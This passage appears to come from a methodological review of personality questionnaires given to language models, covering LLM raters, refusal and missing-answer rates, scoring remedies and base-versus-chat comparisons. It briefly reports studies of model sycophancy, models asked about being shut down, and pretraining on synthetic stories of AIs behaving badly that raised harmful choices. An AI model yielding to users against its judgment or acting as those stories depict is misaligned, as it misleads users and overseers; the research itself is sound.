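| Has an assertive personality | To what extent do you tend to use confident and assertive words or expressions? |

The model answers in one sentence that must include a word such as "always" or "rarely" and give a reason. A second model, GPT-4-Turbo, then rates the sentence from 1 to 5 on the trait, for example from "very conservative" to "very open".

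The explanation can clarify an answer that a simple rule would misread. When the team reversed the list of frequency words, GPT-4-Turbo's answer about disrespectful text changed from "never" to "always". The full answers were that it never writes such text and that it always tries to be respectful, so a rater who reads the whole sentence sees that they agree.

LMLPA's main claimed advantage is that it's less sensitive to the order of the options. When the team reversed the scale on the ordinary BFI, 16 of GPT-4-Turbo's 44 ratings changed, and Cohen's weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.40. With LMLPA, 6 ratings changed and kappa was 0.88.

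That comparison overstates the new method's advantage. The team reversed the scale shown to the respondent for the BFI but the one shown to the rater for LMLPA, so the 0.88 measures how consistently GPT-4-Turbo rates text. The earlier test, in which they reversed the frequency words in the respondent's prompt, is a closer equivalent to the BFI test. It gave a kappa of 0.73, after they had corrected the "never" and "always" answer by hand. This is a smaller improvement on 0.40, and with only 44 items the confidence intervals of the two figures overlap. The BFI test also used the prompt from Miotto and colleagues, which Gupta and colleagues had already found to give different scores from other prompts.

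The rater adds errors of its own, and a high correlation with human ratings under one version of the prompt isn't enough to rule them out. Three of the psychologists rated the same 44 answers, and GPT-4-Turbo's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.83 to 0.88, about as well as people agreed with one another. Llama 3 8B did nearly as well, at 0.75 to 0.84. But when the team reversed the rating scale, Llama 3's kappa was only 0.28, and they stopped using it as a rater.

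Correlation also misses a constant bias. Random rating errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 on each answer shrink to about 0.17 in the average of nine items. But if the rater scores every answer one point too agreeable because the wording is polite, the agreeableness score rises by a full point and the correlation with human ratings stays the same. In an ordinary questionnaire, reverse-keyed items would offset some of this bias, but here the rater assigns the trait level directly and nobody reverses the number afterwards. GPT-4-Turbo was also rating its own answers in these tests, so any quirk in what it treats as "open" could affect both the answer and the rating.

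The scales were internally consistent, with alphas from 0.87 to 0.94 across 250 simulated respondents. But the prompts for those respondents spelled out their traits, with phrases such as "very warm, very kind, very cooperative", which makes consistent answers easy. A principal component analysis, which identifies groups of items that vary together, pointed to four groups instead of the expected five.

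LMLPA suits chat models, which can follow the instruction to answer in one sentence and explain why. Its new questions avoid asking a program about its moods, but they no longer measure quite what the BFI measures, so human norms don't apply to the scores. The answers are still self-descriptions. When a model writes that it never produces disrespectful text, the rater grades that statement rather than a sample of the text the model produces.

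## When a model gives no usable answer

A trait score requires a rating for every item, but models often fail to rate some items. The missing ratings are usually concentrated in particular items, models and prompts, so a tester who drops them can change the score.

### Kinds of failure

Suppose the item is "I am the life of the party" and the scale runs from 1 to 5. The replies below are invented.

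| Failure | Reply | Typical of |
|---|---|---|
| Text that wanders off | "The next section asks about your habits at work." | base models |
| Refusal | "As an AI, I have no personality, so I can't rate this." | chat models |
| Answer off the scale | "7" | either |
| Ambiguous answer | "3 or 4, depending on the party." | either |
| Same number for every item | "4", as for the other 49 items | either |

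Off-topic text and refusals both result in missing data, but they have different causes. A base model that goes off topic has continued the prompt as if it were some other document, and a clearer prompt may fix that. When a chat model refuses, it has usually recognised the task, but its training makes it likely to decline.

When a model answers 7 on a five-point scale, it's safer to treat the answer as missing than to count it as a 5. The 7 could be a moderate rating on a ten-point scale or the number of a later item.

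Some answers are ambiguous because they contain both a refusal and a number. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) excludes these even if the number is on the scale, because the model has declined to answer about a specific society and given a general estimate instead. Similarly, if a model responds to a personality item by saying that it has no personality but most people would say 3, the 3 is an estimate of how most people would answer, not the model's rating of itself.

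Requests can also time out, and a reasoning model can reach its length limit before it answers. These failures come from the tester's set-up and need to be counted separately.

### How often models fail

Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*, rewrote 39 psychological questionnaires as 693 yes-or-no questions and gave them to 17 models. They looked only at the first token of each reply. GPT-2 produced a permitted answer at most 8% of the time in any prompt format, while GPT-4 managed at least 95% in all of them. For several models in between, the result depended on the blank space at the end of the prompt:

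| After "Answer:" | Llama 2 13B (base) | Llama 2 13B Chat | RedPajama 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| a line break | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| nothing | 56% | 100% | 83% |
| one space | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| two spaces | 97% | 100% | 24% |

The zeros probably have a technical cause. The usual token for "Yes" begins with a space, so it doesn't fit after a prompt that already ends in one. A response with a line break before "Yes" would also have counted as a failure. The figures therefore overstate how often the models had no answer, but a tester who used the same first-token rule would have lost the same data.

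A year later, the eight models in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* refused to answer nearly half the questions on three self-report questionnaires, two of which measure the Big Five. The paper suggests that they refused because the questions are introspective.

The share of invalid replies varies widely among current models and is much higher for base models than for chat models. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) gave models four surveys that ask the respondent to judge an invented person, such as a job applicant. The surveys use the same kind of numbered scale as personality questionnaires. The team drew 200 replies to each prompt and ended the base models' prompts with "My response number is". The table gives the lowest and highest share of invalid replies across the four surveys.

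| Model | Base version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 11.0–74.9% | 0.5–1.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0–48.5% | 0.0–4.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.3–77.4% | 1.9–13.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.7–19.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 11.4–32.2% | 0.0% |

Among the human participants, 0.2 to 0.8% of replies were invalid. Many of the base models' invalid replies ignored the requested format, and others listed several options. A few of the chat models' invalid replies were refusals, for instance to make a hiring decision.

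Oddly, the largest base model was the worst at giving usable answers. The team ran it in a compressed form, which may have hurt, but it gave only 2.1% invalid replies on a separate multiple-choice test with three options. It could therefore answer with a number, so something about the survey prompts must have led it to reply in other ways.

Valid answers weren't necessarily informative. On the five-point hiring scale, repeated valid answers from the Mistral and Llama base models had a standard deviation of 1.36 to 1.42, about what picking at random would give.

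The most direct evidence on the Big Five in chat models comes from *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (Shao, Tao and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave nine commercial models seven questionnaires in English and Chinese, including the 50-item IPIP questionnaire. They told the models to answer "N/A" if an item had no stable equivalent for an AI. After up to five attempts per item, 17.8% of the Big Five items still had no rating. The rate was 27.4% for emotional stability, 24.9% for extraversion, 22.0% for conscientiousness, and about 7% on average for agreeableness and openness. Across all seven questionnaires, the rate ranged from 1.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 37.8% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

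Refusal rates also differ widely between models in studies that don't offer "N/A". Wightman and colleagues found that refusals to questions about values ranged from 0.8% in a Mistral model to 20.8% in Claude Opus 4.7. In the study of everyday norms, GPT-5 refused 0.24% of 82,935 requests.

*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) asked eight models about outcomes such as being shut down or losing their memory, using five question formats. GPT-5.6 Sol always gave a valid answer, while Claude Opus 4.8 gave one 63.3% of the time, with 18.4% refusals and 14.7% malformed replies. The share of valid answers also depended on the format. It was 71.9% when the question asked directly how much of one outcome was worth how much of another, and 92.3% when the format graded the outcomes in words. A refusal rate measured with one questionnaire therefore doesn't reliably predict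 the same model's rate on another.

Schelb and colleagues found no refusals when they asked Llama, Qwen and Zephyr chat models to answer the Regulatory Focus Questionnaire in JSON. This isn't a Big Five test; it measures whether people concentrate on making gains or avoiding losses. A plain prompt had produced refusals in less than 0.2% of replies, so JSON could have reduced them only slightly. When the team used the JSON prompt for a moral dilemma about a runaway trolley, 55% of Zephyr's replies were unusable, as were 37 to 57% of those from three very small SmolLM models. Most of the other models had no unusable replies.

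Refusals can also depend on the persona the model is given. In *Behavioral Coherence* (Sharma, Mampally and colleagues, 2026), models filled in a questionnaire on abortion stigma as 627 invented women. This was not a Big Five test either, and its subject is far more sensitive. Over three runs, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused at least once for 107 of the personas and every time for 17. It refused more often for personas who were 15 to 18 years old, had not finished high school, were very religious, or belonged to the "Other" category for race or ethnicity. The four other models in the main analysis completed the questionnaire for all 627. Dropping Llama's refusals would leave a sample that was older, better educated and less religious than the one designed.

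A high rate of valid answers doesn't guarantee that the answers are useful. In Shu and colleagues' experiment, the small model BLOOMZ-1B1 gave a permitted answer to every question in every format, but its answers seldom changed when the researchers reversed the meaning of a statement, so it was probably giving much the same answer to everything. On Hung's question about trading one outcome for another, every scored answer from Claude Opus 4.8 was exactly zero.

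### What missing items do to a score

Suppose that a model answers 4 to all ten items of a scale, five of which are reverse-keyed. The five positively keyed items count as 4 and the others as 6 − 4 = 2, so the trait score is 3.0. Now suppose that the model refuses four of the reverse-keyed items. The score depends on what the tester does about them:

| Treatment of the four refused items | Calculation | Score |
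|---|---|---|
| None needed, because the model answers them | (5 × 4 + 5 × 2) / 10 | 3.0 |
| Leave them out | (5 × 4 + 1 × 2) / 6 | 3.67 |
| Fill the gaps with 3 | (5 × 4 + 1 × 2 + 4 × 3) / 10 | 3.4 |
| Copy the one remaining reverse-keyed item | (5 × 4 + 1 × 2 + 4 × 2) / 10 | 3.0 |

Leaving out the unanswered items unbalances the scale, so the model's habit of answering 4 looks like a moderately high trait level. Filling the gaps with 3 removes about two fifths of the error. Filling them with the model's answer to the remaining reverse-keyed item gives the right result, but only because this model answers every item the same way.

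In general, the error from leaving items out is

$$\bar{x}_{\text{answered}} - \bar{x}_{\text{all}} = m\,(\bar{x}_{\text{answered}} - \bar{x}_{\text{missing}})$$

where $m$ is the share of items that are missing and each $\bar{x}$ is a mean after flipping. In the example, $m$ is 0.4, and the means are 3.67 for the answered items and 2 for the missing ones, so the error is 0.67. If the missing items would have averaged the same as the answered ones, the error would be zero. The trouble is that nobody can observe what they would have averaged.

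The tester can still calculate the lowest and highest scores the model could have received. If all four missing items had counted as 1, the score would be 2.6, and if they had all counted as 5, it would be 4.2. On a five-point scale, this range is $4m$ points wide, where $m$ is the fraction of items missing, so each missing item out of ten adds 0.4 points. At the rate of missing answers that Shao and colleagues report for emotional stability, the average range is 1.1 points wide, which is more than many published differences between models.

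In their results, the missing ratings were mostly for items about emotions, social life and everyday habits, which are the usual material of a Big Five questionnaire. Items about dominance or enjoying cruelty had ratings almost every time, even though one might expect models to avoid such unflattering statements.

### What the remedies hide

The most common remedy is to ask again. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which tests models as stand-ins for survey respondents, reports that retries recovered essentially every response. Retries keep the data complete, but they can hide how often a model refuses. If a model refuses an item 90% of the time and answers 5 otherwise, five attempts will produce at least one answer 41% of the time, and the data will then show only the 5.

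Shao and colleagues also kept any valid answer from the five attempts, even if the model had replied "N/A" earlier, so their 17.8% is the rate at which all five attempts failed. The failure rate for first attempts would also be 17.8% if the same items failed every time, but about 71% if every item was equally likely to fail and the attempts were independent, because 0.71 to the fifth power is about 0.18. The true rate is probably between the two, and the team could calculate it because they kept every reply. In Sharma and colleagues' experiment, 17% of personas had at least one refusal in three runs, but less than 3% had no valid run.

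If a model misunderstands a prompt, rewording it can produce a usable answer. Shu and colleagues suggest a pilot test that compares several prompts and keeps the one with the most valid answers. Stating the answer format more clearly is harmless, but different prompts also produce different scores. Choosing a prompt therefore also affects the model's personality profile, and the published result won't show what scores the rejected prompts would have produced. A pilot that counts only valid answers may even favour a prompt to which the model always replies "A".

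Some testers exclude models that answer too few questions. Hung's main analysis required complete data, so it left out three of the eight models, including Claude, even though all eight had passed a 50-question screening test. The remaining five are the ones that answer most readily, so their average doesn't describe chat models in general.

Wightman and colleagues removed the eight questions that at least one model had not answered, most of them on controversial topics or specific institutions. This changed each model's overall agreement with human respondents by no more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing questions could have a larger effect on a ten-item personality scale, where each item makes up more of the score.

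Imputation means filling a gap with an estimate, such as the midpoint of the scale or the average of the model's other answers. Filling in the midpoint pulls every score toward 3. Filling in the average leaves the score unchanged but makes the items look more consistent with one another than they were, which inflates Cronbach's alpha. In both cases, a reader of the finished table can't tell the imputed ratings from the real ones.

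Forcing an option, through constrained decoding for example, makes the valid-answer rate 100% by design, so the rate no longer contains any information.

Offering "not applicable" is the only one of these remedies that makes missing answers more visible, but it also encourages them. A model that would have answered 2 may choose "not applicable" instead, so the rates aren't comparable with refusal rates from studies that didn't offer that option. The rates also depend on the prompt's wording. When Shao and colleagues repeated their test with a slightly different prompt, the share of unanswered items changed more on the Big Five questionnaire than on the other six. The tests were two months apart, so updates to the models may have contributed. The team also coded refusals, empty replies and unreadable answers as "NA", so readers can't tell from the published rate how often a model judged that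 an item didn't apply.

### Missing data or the most accurate answer?

A chat model has no belongings, so if it rates "I leave my belongings around" as very inaccurate, the answer is literally true, but it counts as evidence of tidiness under the scoring key. The midpoint would give a moderate score with just as little justification. "Not applicable" is the best answer available for such an item, and filling in a rating would replace a correct answer with a false one.

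Shao and colleagues argue that ordinary missing-data methods would discard real information, because the missing answers follow a pattern. Using only that pattern, a classifier could identify which of the nine models had filled in the questionnaires in roughly 67 to 78% of cases, compared with 11% by chance.

That shows that the gaps are characteristic of each model, but not that they accurately mark the items that don't apply to it. Kimi-K2 left 34.1% of items unanswered in English and only 6.5% in Chinese, though the language of a question doesn't change whether a program has belongings. Gemini 2.5 Flash left 16.8% unanswered and the smaller Flash-Lite left 1.9%, though neither model has a social life. A refusal may be a stock phrase from training that only some wordings trigger. Models can also refuse items that do apply to a chatbot, such as whether it pays attention to details.

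How to treat an unusable response depends on what the score is for. If a model is playing a 34-year-old nurse, questions about belongings and parties apply to the nurse, so a refusal is missing data and the simulation has failed for that item. If the aim is to describe the chatbot itself, a refusal is part of its behavior and should be reported alongside the score, without being converted to a number. A base model's wandering text is hardly ever an opinion about the item, so it is reasonable to treat it as missing data in either case.

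### What to report

The basic figure is the valid-answer rate on the first attempt:

$$V = \frac{\text{first attempts that yield exactly one permitted rating}}{\text{first attempts}}$$

Here is an invented report for one chat model that answered a 50-item questionnaire 20 times:

| Entry | Result |
|---|---|
| Valid on the first attempt | 870 of 1,000 (87.0%) |
| Refusals | 96 |
| Ambiguous answers | 14 |
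| Answers off the scale | 3 |
| Technical failures | 17 |
| Valid after up to two retries | 941 of 1,000 (94.1%) |
| Item with the lowest first-attempt rate | "Get stressed out easily", 5 of 20 |
| Rule for missing items | no trait score for a run with fewer than 8 of the 10 ratings |

A study of several models needs one such table for each model, because an average over models would hide the differences described above. It also needs the valid-answer rate for every item. An overall rate of 94% could mean that every item occasionally gets no valid answer, or that three of the 50 items never get one. If those three all measure the same trait, that trait's score is based on only seven items, while the other traits' scores are based on all ten.

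The rule in the last row allows at most two missing items per trait, so the possible scores span at most 0.8 points. A stricter rule could also require at least three ratings each from the positively keyed and reverse-keyed items, to keep the scale roughly balanced. Rules about missing items can't detect a model that gives every item the same number, so the report also has to include how often the model chose each number.

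It's best to decide how to handle unusable answers before collecting any data, because different rules give different scores and it's easy to prefer the one that gives the tidier result. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* is a good example of how to report departures from a plan. Its preregistration allowed up to three further attempts after a failed request, but the researchers didn't make them for 84 GPT-5 requests that returned nothing. The paper reports this, breaks the 84 down into 74 failed requests, nine replies that hit the length limit and one empty reply, and notes that every affected question still had four of its five answers.

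## What changes between a base model and its chat version

The main studies that give Big Five questionnaires to both base and chat models all find that chat models answer more consistently. But the studies define consistency differently, and some also ask base and chat models the questions in different ways.

### An early comparison without matched pairs

*Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models* compared three models without instruction tuning (BART, GPT-Neo and GPT-NeoX) with three instruction-tuned ones (T0++, Alpaca and GPT-3.5). The zero-shot prompts differed from model to model.

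Its measure of consistency was the standard deviation of a model's ratings within one trait, after flipping the ratings on reverse-keyed items. The team assumed that a respondent with a stable level of extraversion should rate all the extraversion items at about that level. For comparison, the team calculated the same figure for each of 619,150 people who had taken the IPIP-NEO-120 and averaged the results.

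| Respondent | Instruction-tuned | Standard deviation, lowest to highest trait | Average of the five traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | no | 1.73–2.00 | 1.87 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | no | 1.41–1.58 | 1.47 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | no | 1.14–1.56 | 1.33 |
| T0++ 11B | yes | 0.47–1.05 | 0.84 |
| Alpaca 7B | yes | 0.87–1.08 | 0.96 |
| GPT-3.5 175B | yes | 1.22–1.76 | 1.54 |
| People | | 0.99–1.06 | 1.03 |

Alpaca was as consistent as people, but GPT-3.5 was less consistent than people on every trait, and on average less consistent than GPT-Neo and GPT-NeoX, which had no instruction tuning. The paper nevertheless concludes that both Alpaca and GPT-3.5 are as consistent as people.

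BART's standard deviations are the largest that its mean scores allow. This can only happen if every rating was a 1 or a 5 after flipping, as it would be if the model chose the same extreme option for every item.

None of the six models is the chat version of another. Alpaca is a tuned version of LLaMA 7B, which the team didn't test. The models also differ in size, design, training text and prompt, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of instruction tuning. The paper acknowledges that its measure also has a weakness, because a model that answers 3 to everything has a standard deviation of zero but no discernible personality.

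### Six pairs with the same prompts

Serapio-García and colleagues made a much better comparison. Twelve of their 18 models form the six matched pairs, and both models in a pair received the same prompts for the same 1,250 simulated respondents. *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits* appeared in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2025, and its abstract reports stronger evidence of reliability and validity for larger and instruction-tuned models. The detailed figures below come from the preprint.

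Cronbach's alpha on the IPIP-NEO ranged from −0.55 to 0.67 for the base model PaLM 62B, while the reliability statistics for its instruction-tuned counterpart, Flan-PaLM 62B, averaged in the mid to high 0.90s. The Llama 2 pairs showed the same pattern at all three sizes. Mistral 7B was unreliable in both versions, though the tuned version's statistics were about 2.7 times as high. Reliability generally improved with size among instruction-tuned models, but not among base models of the same family.

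Cronbach's alpha is negative when items tend to move in opposite directions after reverse-keyed items are flipped, because each respondent's high and low ratings then cancel in the total.

Suppose a scale has four items, two of them reverse-keyed, and each item has a variance of 1. The respondents ignore the content and differ only in how high they tend to rate, so every pair of raw ratings correlates at 0.5. Reverse-scoring the two reverse-keyed items changes the correlation to −0.5 for the four pairs that mix the two kinds of item and leaves the other two pairs at 0.5. The variance of the total is then 4 + 2 × (2 × 0.5 − 4 × 0.5) = 2, and alpha is 4/3 × (1 − 4/2) = −1.33.

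On a long scale, a tiny negative correlation is enough. The IPIP-NEO has 60 items per trait. If they all have the same variance and their average correlation is $\bar{r}$, then

$$\alpha = \frac{60\,\bar{r}}{1 + 59\,\bar{r}}$$

Solving for the average correlation gives these values:

| Alpha | Average correlation between two items |
|---|---|
| −0.55 | −0.006 |
| 0.67 | 0.033 |
| 0.95 | 0.24 |

PaLM's best and worst scales were therefore much more alike than their alphas were. On both, the items were almost uncorrelated on average. The best scale's alpha of 0.67 is close to the usual threshold of 0.70 only because the scale has so many items.

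The validity results don't depend on scale length in the same way. Serapio-García and colleagues required each trait's correlation between the IPIP-NEO and the BFI to exceed its correlations with the other four traits by at least 0.40 on average.

| Pair | Same-trait correlation, base | Same-trait correlation, tuned | Margin, base | Margin, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | 0.05 | 0.87 | −0.24 | 0.41 |
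| Llama 2 7B | −0.01 | 0.59 | −0.03 | 0.15 |
| Llama 2 13B | −0.01 | 0.82 | −0.05 | 0.29 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.00 | 0.82 | −0.02 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.03 | 0.28 | −0.01 | 0.09 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.40 |

(The preprint's text gives 0.83 and 0.80 for the two larger Llama 2 chat models, while its summary table gives 0.82 for both. The difference is too small to matter.)

All six base models had same-trait correlations close to zero. A respondent that scored as extraverted on one inventory was no more likely than any other to do so on the second. The tuned models did far better, but only Flan-PaLM and Mixtral reached the required margin. For the smallest Llama 2 chat model, the average correlation between different traits was about 0.44, not far below the 0.59 for the same trait. Its answers were related across inventories, but they didn't separate the five traits well.

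The base models also mostly failed the tests of criterion validity, such as whether extraversion goes with positive emotions. One exception was agreeableness in the PaLM family. PaLM 62B's agreeableness scores were related to its aggression scores much as they are in people, and size seemed to matter more than tuning for this result. But its openness scores correlated negatively with creativity, while in people the correlation is positive.

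### Six pairs with different prompts

*The Personality Illusion* also compared six pairs of small open models, collecting 27 answers per item from each model. The base models' prompt ended in "My rating is", and the chat models got a different prompt. Besides the BFI, the models answered a questionnaire on self-regulation, the ability to control one's impulses and pursue goals.

The team used a logistic regression to predict from the scores whether a model was a base or a chat model:

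| Trait | Coefficient | Odds of being a chat model, per standard deviation of the trait | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 1.48 | × 4.4 | yes |
| Agreeableness | 0.74 | × 2.1 | yes |
| Neuroticism | −1.20 | × 0.3 | yes |
| Extraversion | −0.12 | × 0.9 | no |
| Conscientiousness | −0.61 | × 0.5 | no |

Chat models scored higher than base models on openness and agreeableness and lower on neuroticism. The paper reports differences of about 1.5, 0.5 and 1 standard deviations, respectively, but these sizes don't follow from its coefficients, which describe how well one score predicts whether a model is base or chat when the other scores stay the same. The direction of the differences is therefore better established than their size.

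The chat models' scores also varied less, but the paper gives two sets of figures for the reduction. In the introduction, "variability" is reported to have fallen by 40.0% for the Big Five and 45.1% for self-regulation, with no statistic named. In a figure caption, the median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance of a score from the median, is reported to have fallen by 60 to 66%. Outliers have little effect on this measure, so both sets of figures could be correct if most of the scores moved closer together while a few stayed far away. In a separate test, the reduction was significant for every trait except agreeableness.

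The third difference was in how the traits related to one another. In people, self-regulation tends to go with conscientiousness, openness, agreeableness and low neuroticism. The chat models showed all four associations, while the base models showed only weaker ones with conscientiousness and agreeableness.

*Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) tested 244 models from 49 families with a Big Five inventory and found a similar shift. Its comparisons of base and instruction-tuned versions suggest that tuning moves scores towards socially desirable traits. However, differences between models accounted for only 3% of the total variance in scores, so even a systematic shift may be small compared with other sources of variation.

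Tuning doesn't always produce a flattering profile. Li and colleagues found that without a persona, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored around 3 on most traits, unlike the 70-billion-parameter version.

### Do the more consistent answers predict behaviour?

If tuning gave models something like a personality, their questionnaire scores should predict what they do. *The Personality Illusion* tested this with 12 chat models, including large ones such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks came from psychology experiments:

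| Behaviour | What the model did |
|---|---|
| Risk-taking | chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, where a bad card ends the game |
| Stereotyping | assigned positive and negative words to two social groups |
| Honesty | answered factual questions, stated its confidence, then rated its confidence again |
| Sycophancy | answered a moral dilemma, then answered again after a user had disagreed |

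The honesty task measured overconfidence and how well the two confidence ratings agreed. For each trait and measure, the team noted the direction of the relationship in people. For example, extraverts tend to take more risks.

About 24% of the relationships between traits and behaviour were statistically significant. Of these, 52% went in the same direction as in humans, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Only Qwen3 235B matched the human direction clearly more often than chance, at 82%. GPT-4o reached 68% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 64%, but there were too few comparisons to distinguish either from guessing.

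Similarly, telling the models to be agreeable sharply raised their self-reported agreeableness but hardly changed their tendency to give in to a user who disagreed.

Broad traits predict specific behaviour poorly in people too, so these results are weaker evidence against the questionnaires than they seem. A later paper from the same group, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, notes that correlations between a Big Five trait and a particular behaviour rarely exceed 0.20 in humans. A model whose trait scores predicted its behaviour as well as people's do could still look incoherent in a small experiment.

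The group therefore compared the Big Five questionnaires with questions about the specific task, such as whether the model intended to turn cards over carefully. The models answered the questions and did the task in the same conversation. The task-specific answers correlated with behaviour at 0.40 on average for risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, about as well as people's intentions predict their actions. The best Big Five correlations for the same tasks were 0.06 to 0.07. Across all four tasks, 3 of 88 Big Five correlations were significant at the 5% level, slightly fewer than expected by chance.

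Even the task-specific answers predicted behaviour less well when the questions and the task were in separate conversations. For sycophancy the relationship collapsed, which suggests that the models had been matching their behaviour to the answers still visible in the prompt. Writing new items for language models doesn't seem to solve the problem. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Does Not Predict LLM Behavior*, built a 300-item questionnaire around things that language models do and gave it to 25 models, but the scores didn't predict their behaviour.

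*The Personality Illusion* gave the behavioural tasks only to chat models, because their self-reports were more stable. It therefore can't show whether tuning strengthened or weakened the relationship between self-report and behaviour. Tuning made the questionnaire answers more stable, but they were still poor predictors of how the models would act.

### Changing what a base model has read

Pretraining, like chat training, could change a personality score. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained several base models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied the material about AI in their training text. They trained some on ordinary web text. For others, they filtered out most discussion of AI, or added synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well or badly in high-stakes situations. The added documents made up about 1% of the text.

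The team then gave the base models TRAIT, the situation-based test from *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*. Each question has four options, two indicating a high level of the trait and two a low level, so random choices would give a score of 50%. The prompt described the model as an AI system and ended in "Choice: (". The team took the letter from A to D with the highest probability as the answer. They repeated the questions in several prompt formats, six according to the text of the appendix and eight according to the captions.

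Big Five scores hardly differed between the models, though the method could detect other differences. On two-option questions about AI safety, the share of harmful choices was 9% with the positive documents, 51% with the negative ones and 45% with ordinary web text. TRAIT itself also showed some differences in Machiavellianism and psychopathy. So the documents seem to have changed the models' predictions of how an AI would act in the situations described, without changing its general personality much.

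In this experiment, the team prepared every base model for the test's format by including about a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions late in training. The models had no chat training yet, but their training data included many documents in which a letter follows a list of options. This also matters for the comparison with chat models, because the term "base model" covers models with very different amounts of training on answering questions.

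The model trained on little text about AI scored closer to 50% than the others did. Tice and colleagues suggest that its Big Five scores reflect neutral expectations of AI systems, but that it answered more randomly on the darker traits because it had a poor understanding of how an AI should behave. A score near 50% fits either explanation, which makes it hard to interpret, and the same problem affects the comparison of base and chat models.

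### How a prompt can imitate an effect of training

In *The Personality Illusion*, the base and chat models received different prompts, so either the prompts or the training could have caused the difference in scores. Serapio-García and colleagues avoided this problem by giving both models the same text. But that text doesn't suit both models equally, because only the chat model has been trained to follow instructions.

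A base model may fail to answer in the required format before its consistency can be measured, as often happened in the surveys by Weeber and colleagues. Serapio-García and colleagues' scoring method would have turned such failures into normal-looking ratings.

A simple model shows what this could do to a profile. Suppose that a base model and its chat version have exactly the same tendency $t$ on a trait, but the base model misses the point of the prompt for a share $q$ of the items and then picks a rating at random. Random ratings average 3, so the expected score is

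$$\text{score} = (1 - q)\,t + 3q$$

With invented tendencies and $q = 0.5$, the scores would be:

| Trait | Chat model | Base model with half its answers random |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Agreeableness | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| Neuroticism | 2.0 | 2.5 |

If training changed only how often the model answers the question instead of responding at random, the chat model would still look more open, more agreeable and less neurotic. The base model's random answers would also make its scores vary more and weaken the associations between traits. All three differences that *The Personality Illusion* reports could therefore arise this way.

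The base models may not have answered at random. Random answers would pull every trait towards 3 by the same proportion, so chat models with high conscientiousness should also have scored higher on that trait than their base versions. The paper found no significant difference, and the coefficient was negative. This is only weak evidence against random answering, because the regression held the other traits constant. Comparing the average scores for each pair would be a better test.

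Alpha is also a problem, because in Serapio-García and colleagues' design it depends on how coherently the answers shift from one biography to the next. A base model might always rate sociable items at about 4 and quiet items at about 2, whatever the biography. Those answers are sensible and describe one stable, fairly extraverted character. But they vary only because of noise from the wording of the prompts, and if that noise is unrelated between items, alpha and the correlation between the two inventories will both be close to zero.

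The studies have in fact measured three kinds of consistency:

| Study | What stays the same | What varies | A consistent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models* | the model and prompt | the items of one trait | gives similar ratings after flipping |
| Serapio-García and colleagues | the model and questionnaire | biographies and wording | shifts all items of a trait together |
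| *The Personality Illusion* | the model and item | system prompt, temperature and run | gives nearly the same score each time |

The base model in the example would do well on the first and third of these tests and fail the second. The results of Serapio-García and colleagues are strong evidence that instruction tuning makes models better at playing many characters when told to, but much weaker evidence that base models have no stable tendencies.

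The evidence on how much the format matters is tentative and mixed. Given a stem, the base models in *The Personality Illusion* showed two of the four human associations with self-regulation, so their answers weren't pure noise, though a habit of preferring certain numbers can also produce such correlations. Mistral 7B Instruct remained unreliable in Serapio-García and colleagues' tests despite its instruction tuning, so some ability to follow instructions evidently isn't enough for reliable answers.

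### A design that could separate the two

To separate the effects of training from those of prompt format, a researcher would give both the base model and its chat version three types of prompt: a plain instruction, a prompt ending in a stem such as "My rating is", and a few-shot prompt with rated examples unrelated to personality. The chat model would receive each prompt with and without its chat template, for a total of nine conditions across the two models.

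Every condition would have to use the same scoring method. Option scoring is the obvious choice because it works for both models, and a low total probability on the permitted ratings would indicate that the prompt had failed in that condition.

The outcome could be the correlation between the same trait's scores on two inventories. These invented results show what the two explanations predict:

| Prompt | Chat model | Base model, if format was the obstacle | Base model, if consistency comes from chat training |
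|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Stem | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Few-shot | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.15 |

With the instruction, the gap between the base and chat models is 0.80 whether or not format was the obstacle, so it can't distinguish the two explanations. With the few-shot prompt, the gap shrinks to 0.05 if format was the obstacle and only to 0.65 if it wasn't. The change in the gap between prompts therefore helps distinguish the explanations. An improvement in the base model alone would be ambiguous, since examples might make any model's answers more regular.

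The design also needs items with a known answer. For example, if the biography includes "I talk to strangers on every train journey", a model that can use the response format should give "Is talkative" a high rating. If the base model fails such items even with examples, its personality scores in that condition aren't interpretable. If it passes them but is still inconsistent on the ordinary items, trouble with the format is no longer a convincing explanation.

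To measure stable tendencies as well as role-playing, the researcher would repeat all the conditions without biographies and compare ratings across items and rewordings. This would identify a base model whose ratings describe the same character every time, regardless of the biography.

The BFI and the IPIP-NEO-120 have 164 items in total. Fifty biographies and five wordings make 250 respondents, so the nine conditions require 369,000 readings per pair. This is a manageable number, fewer than Serapio-García and colleagues collected for a single model.

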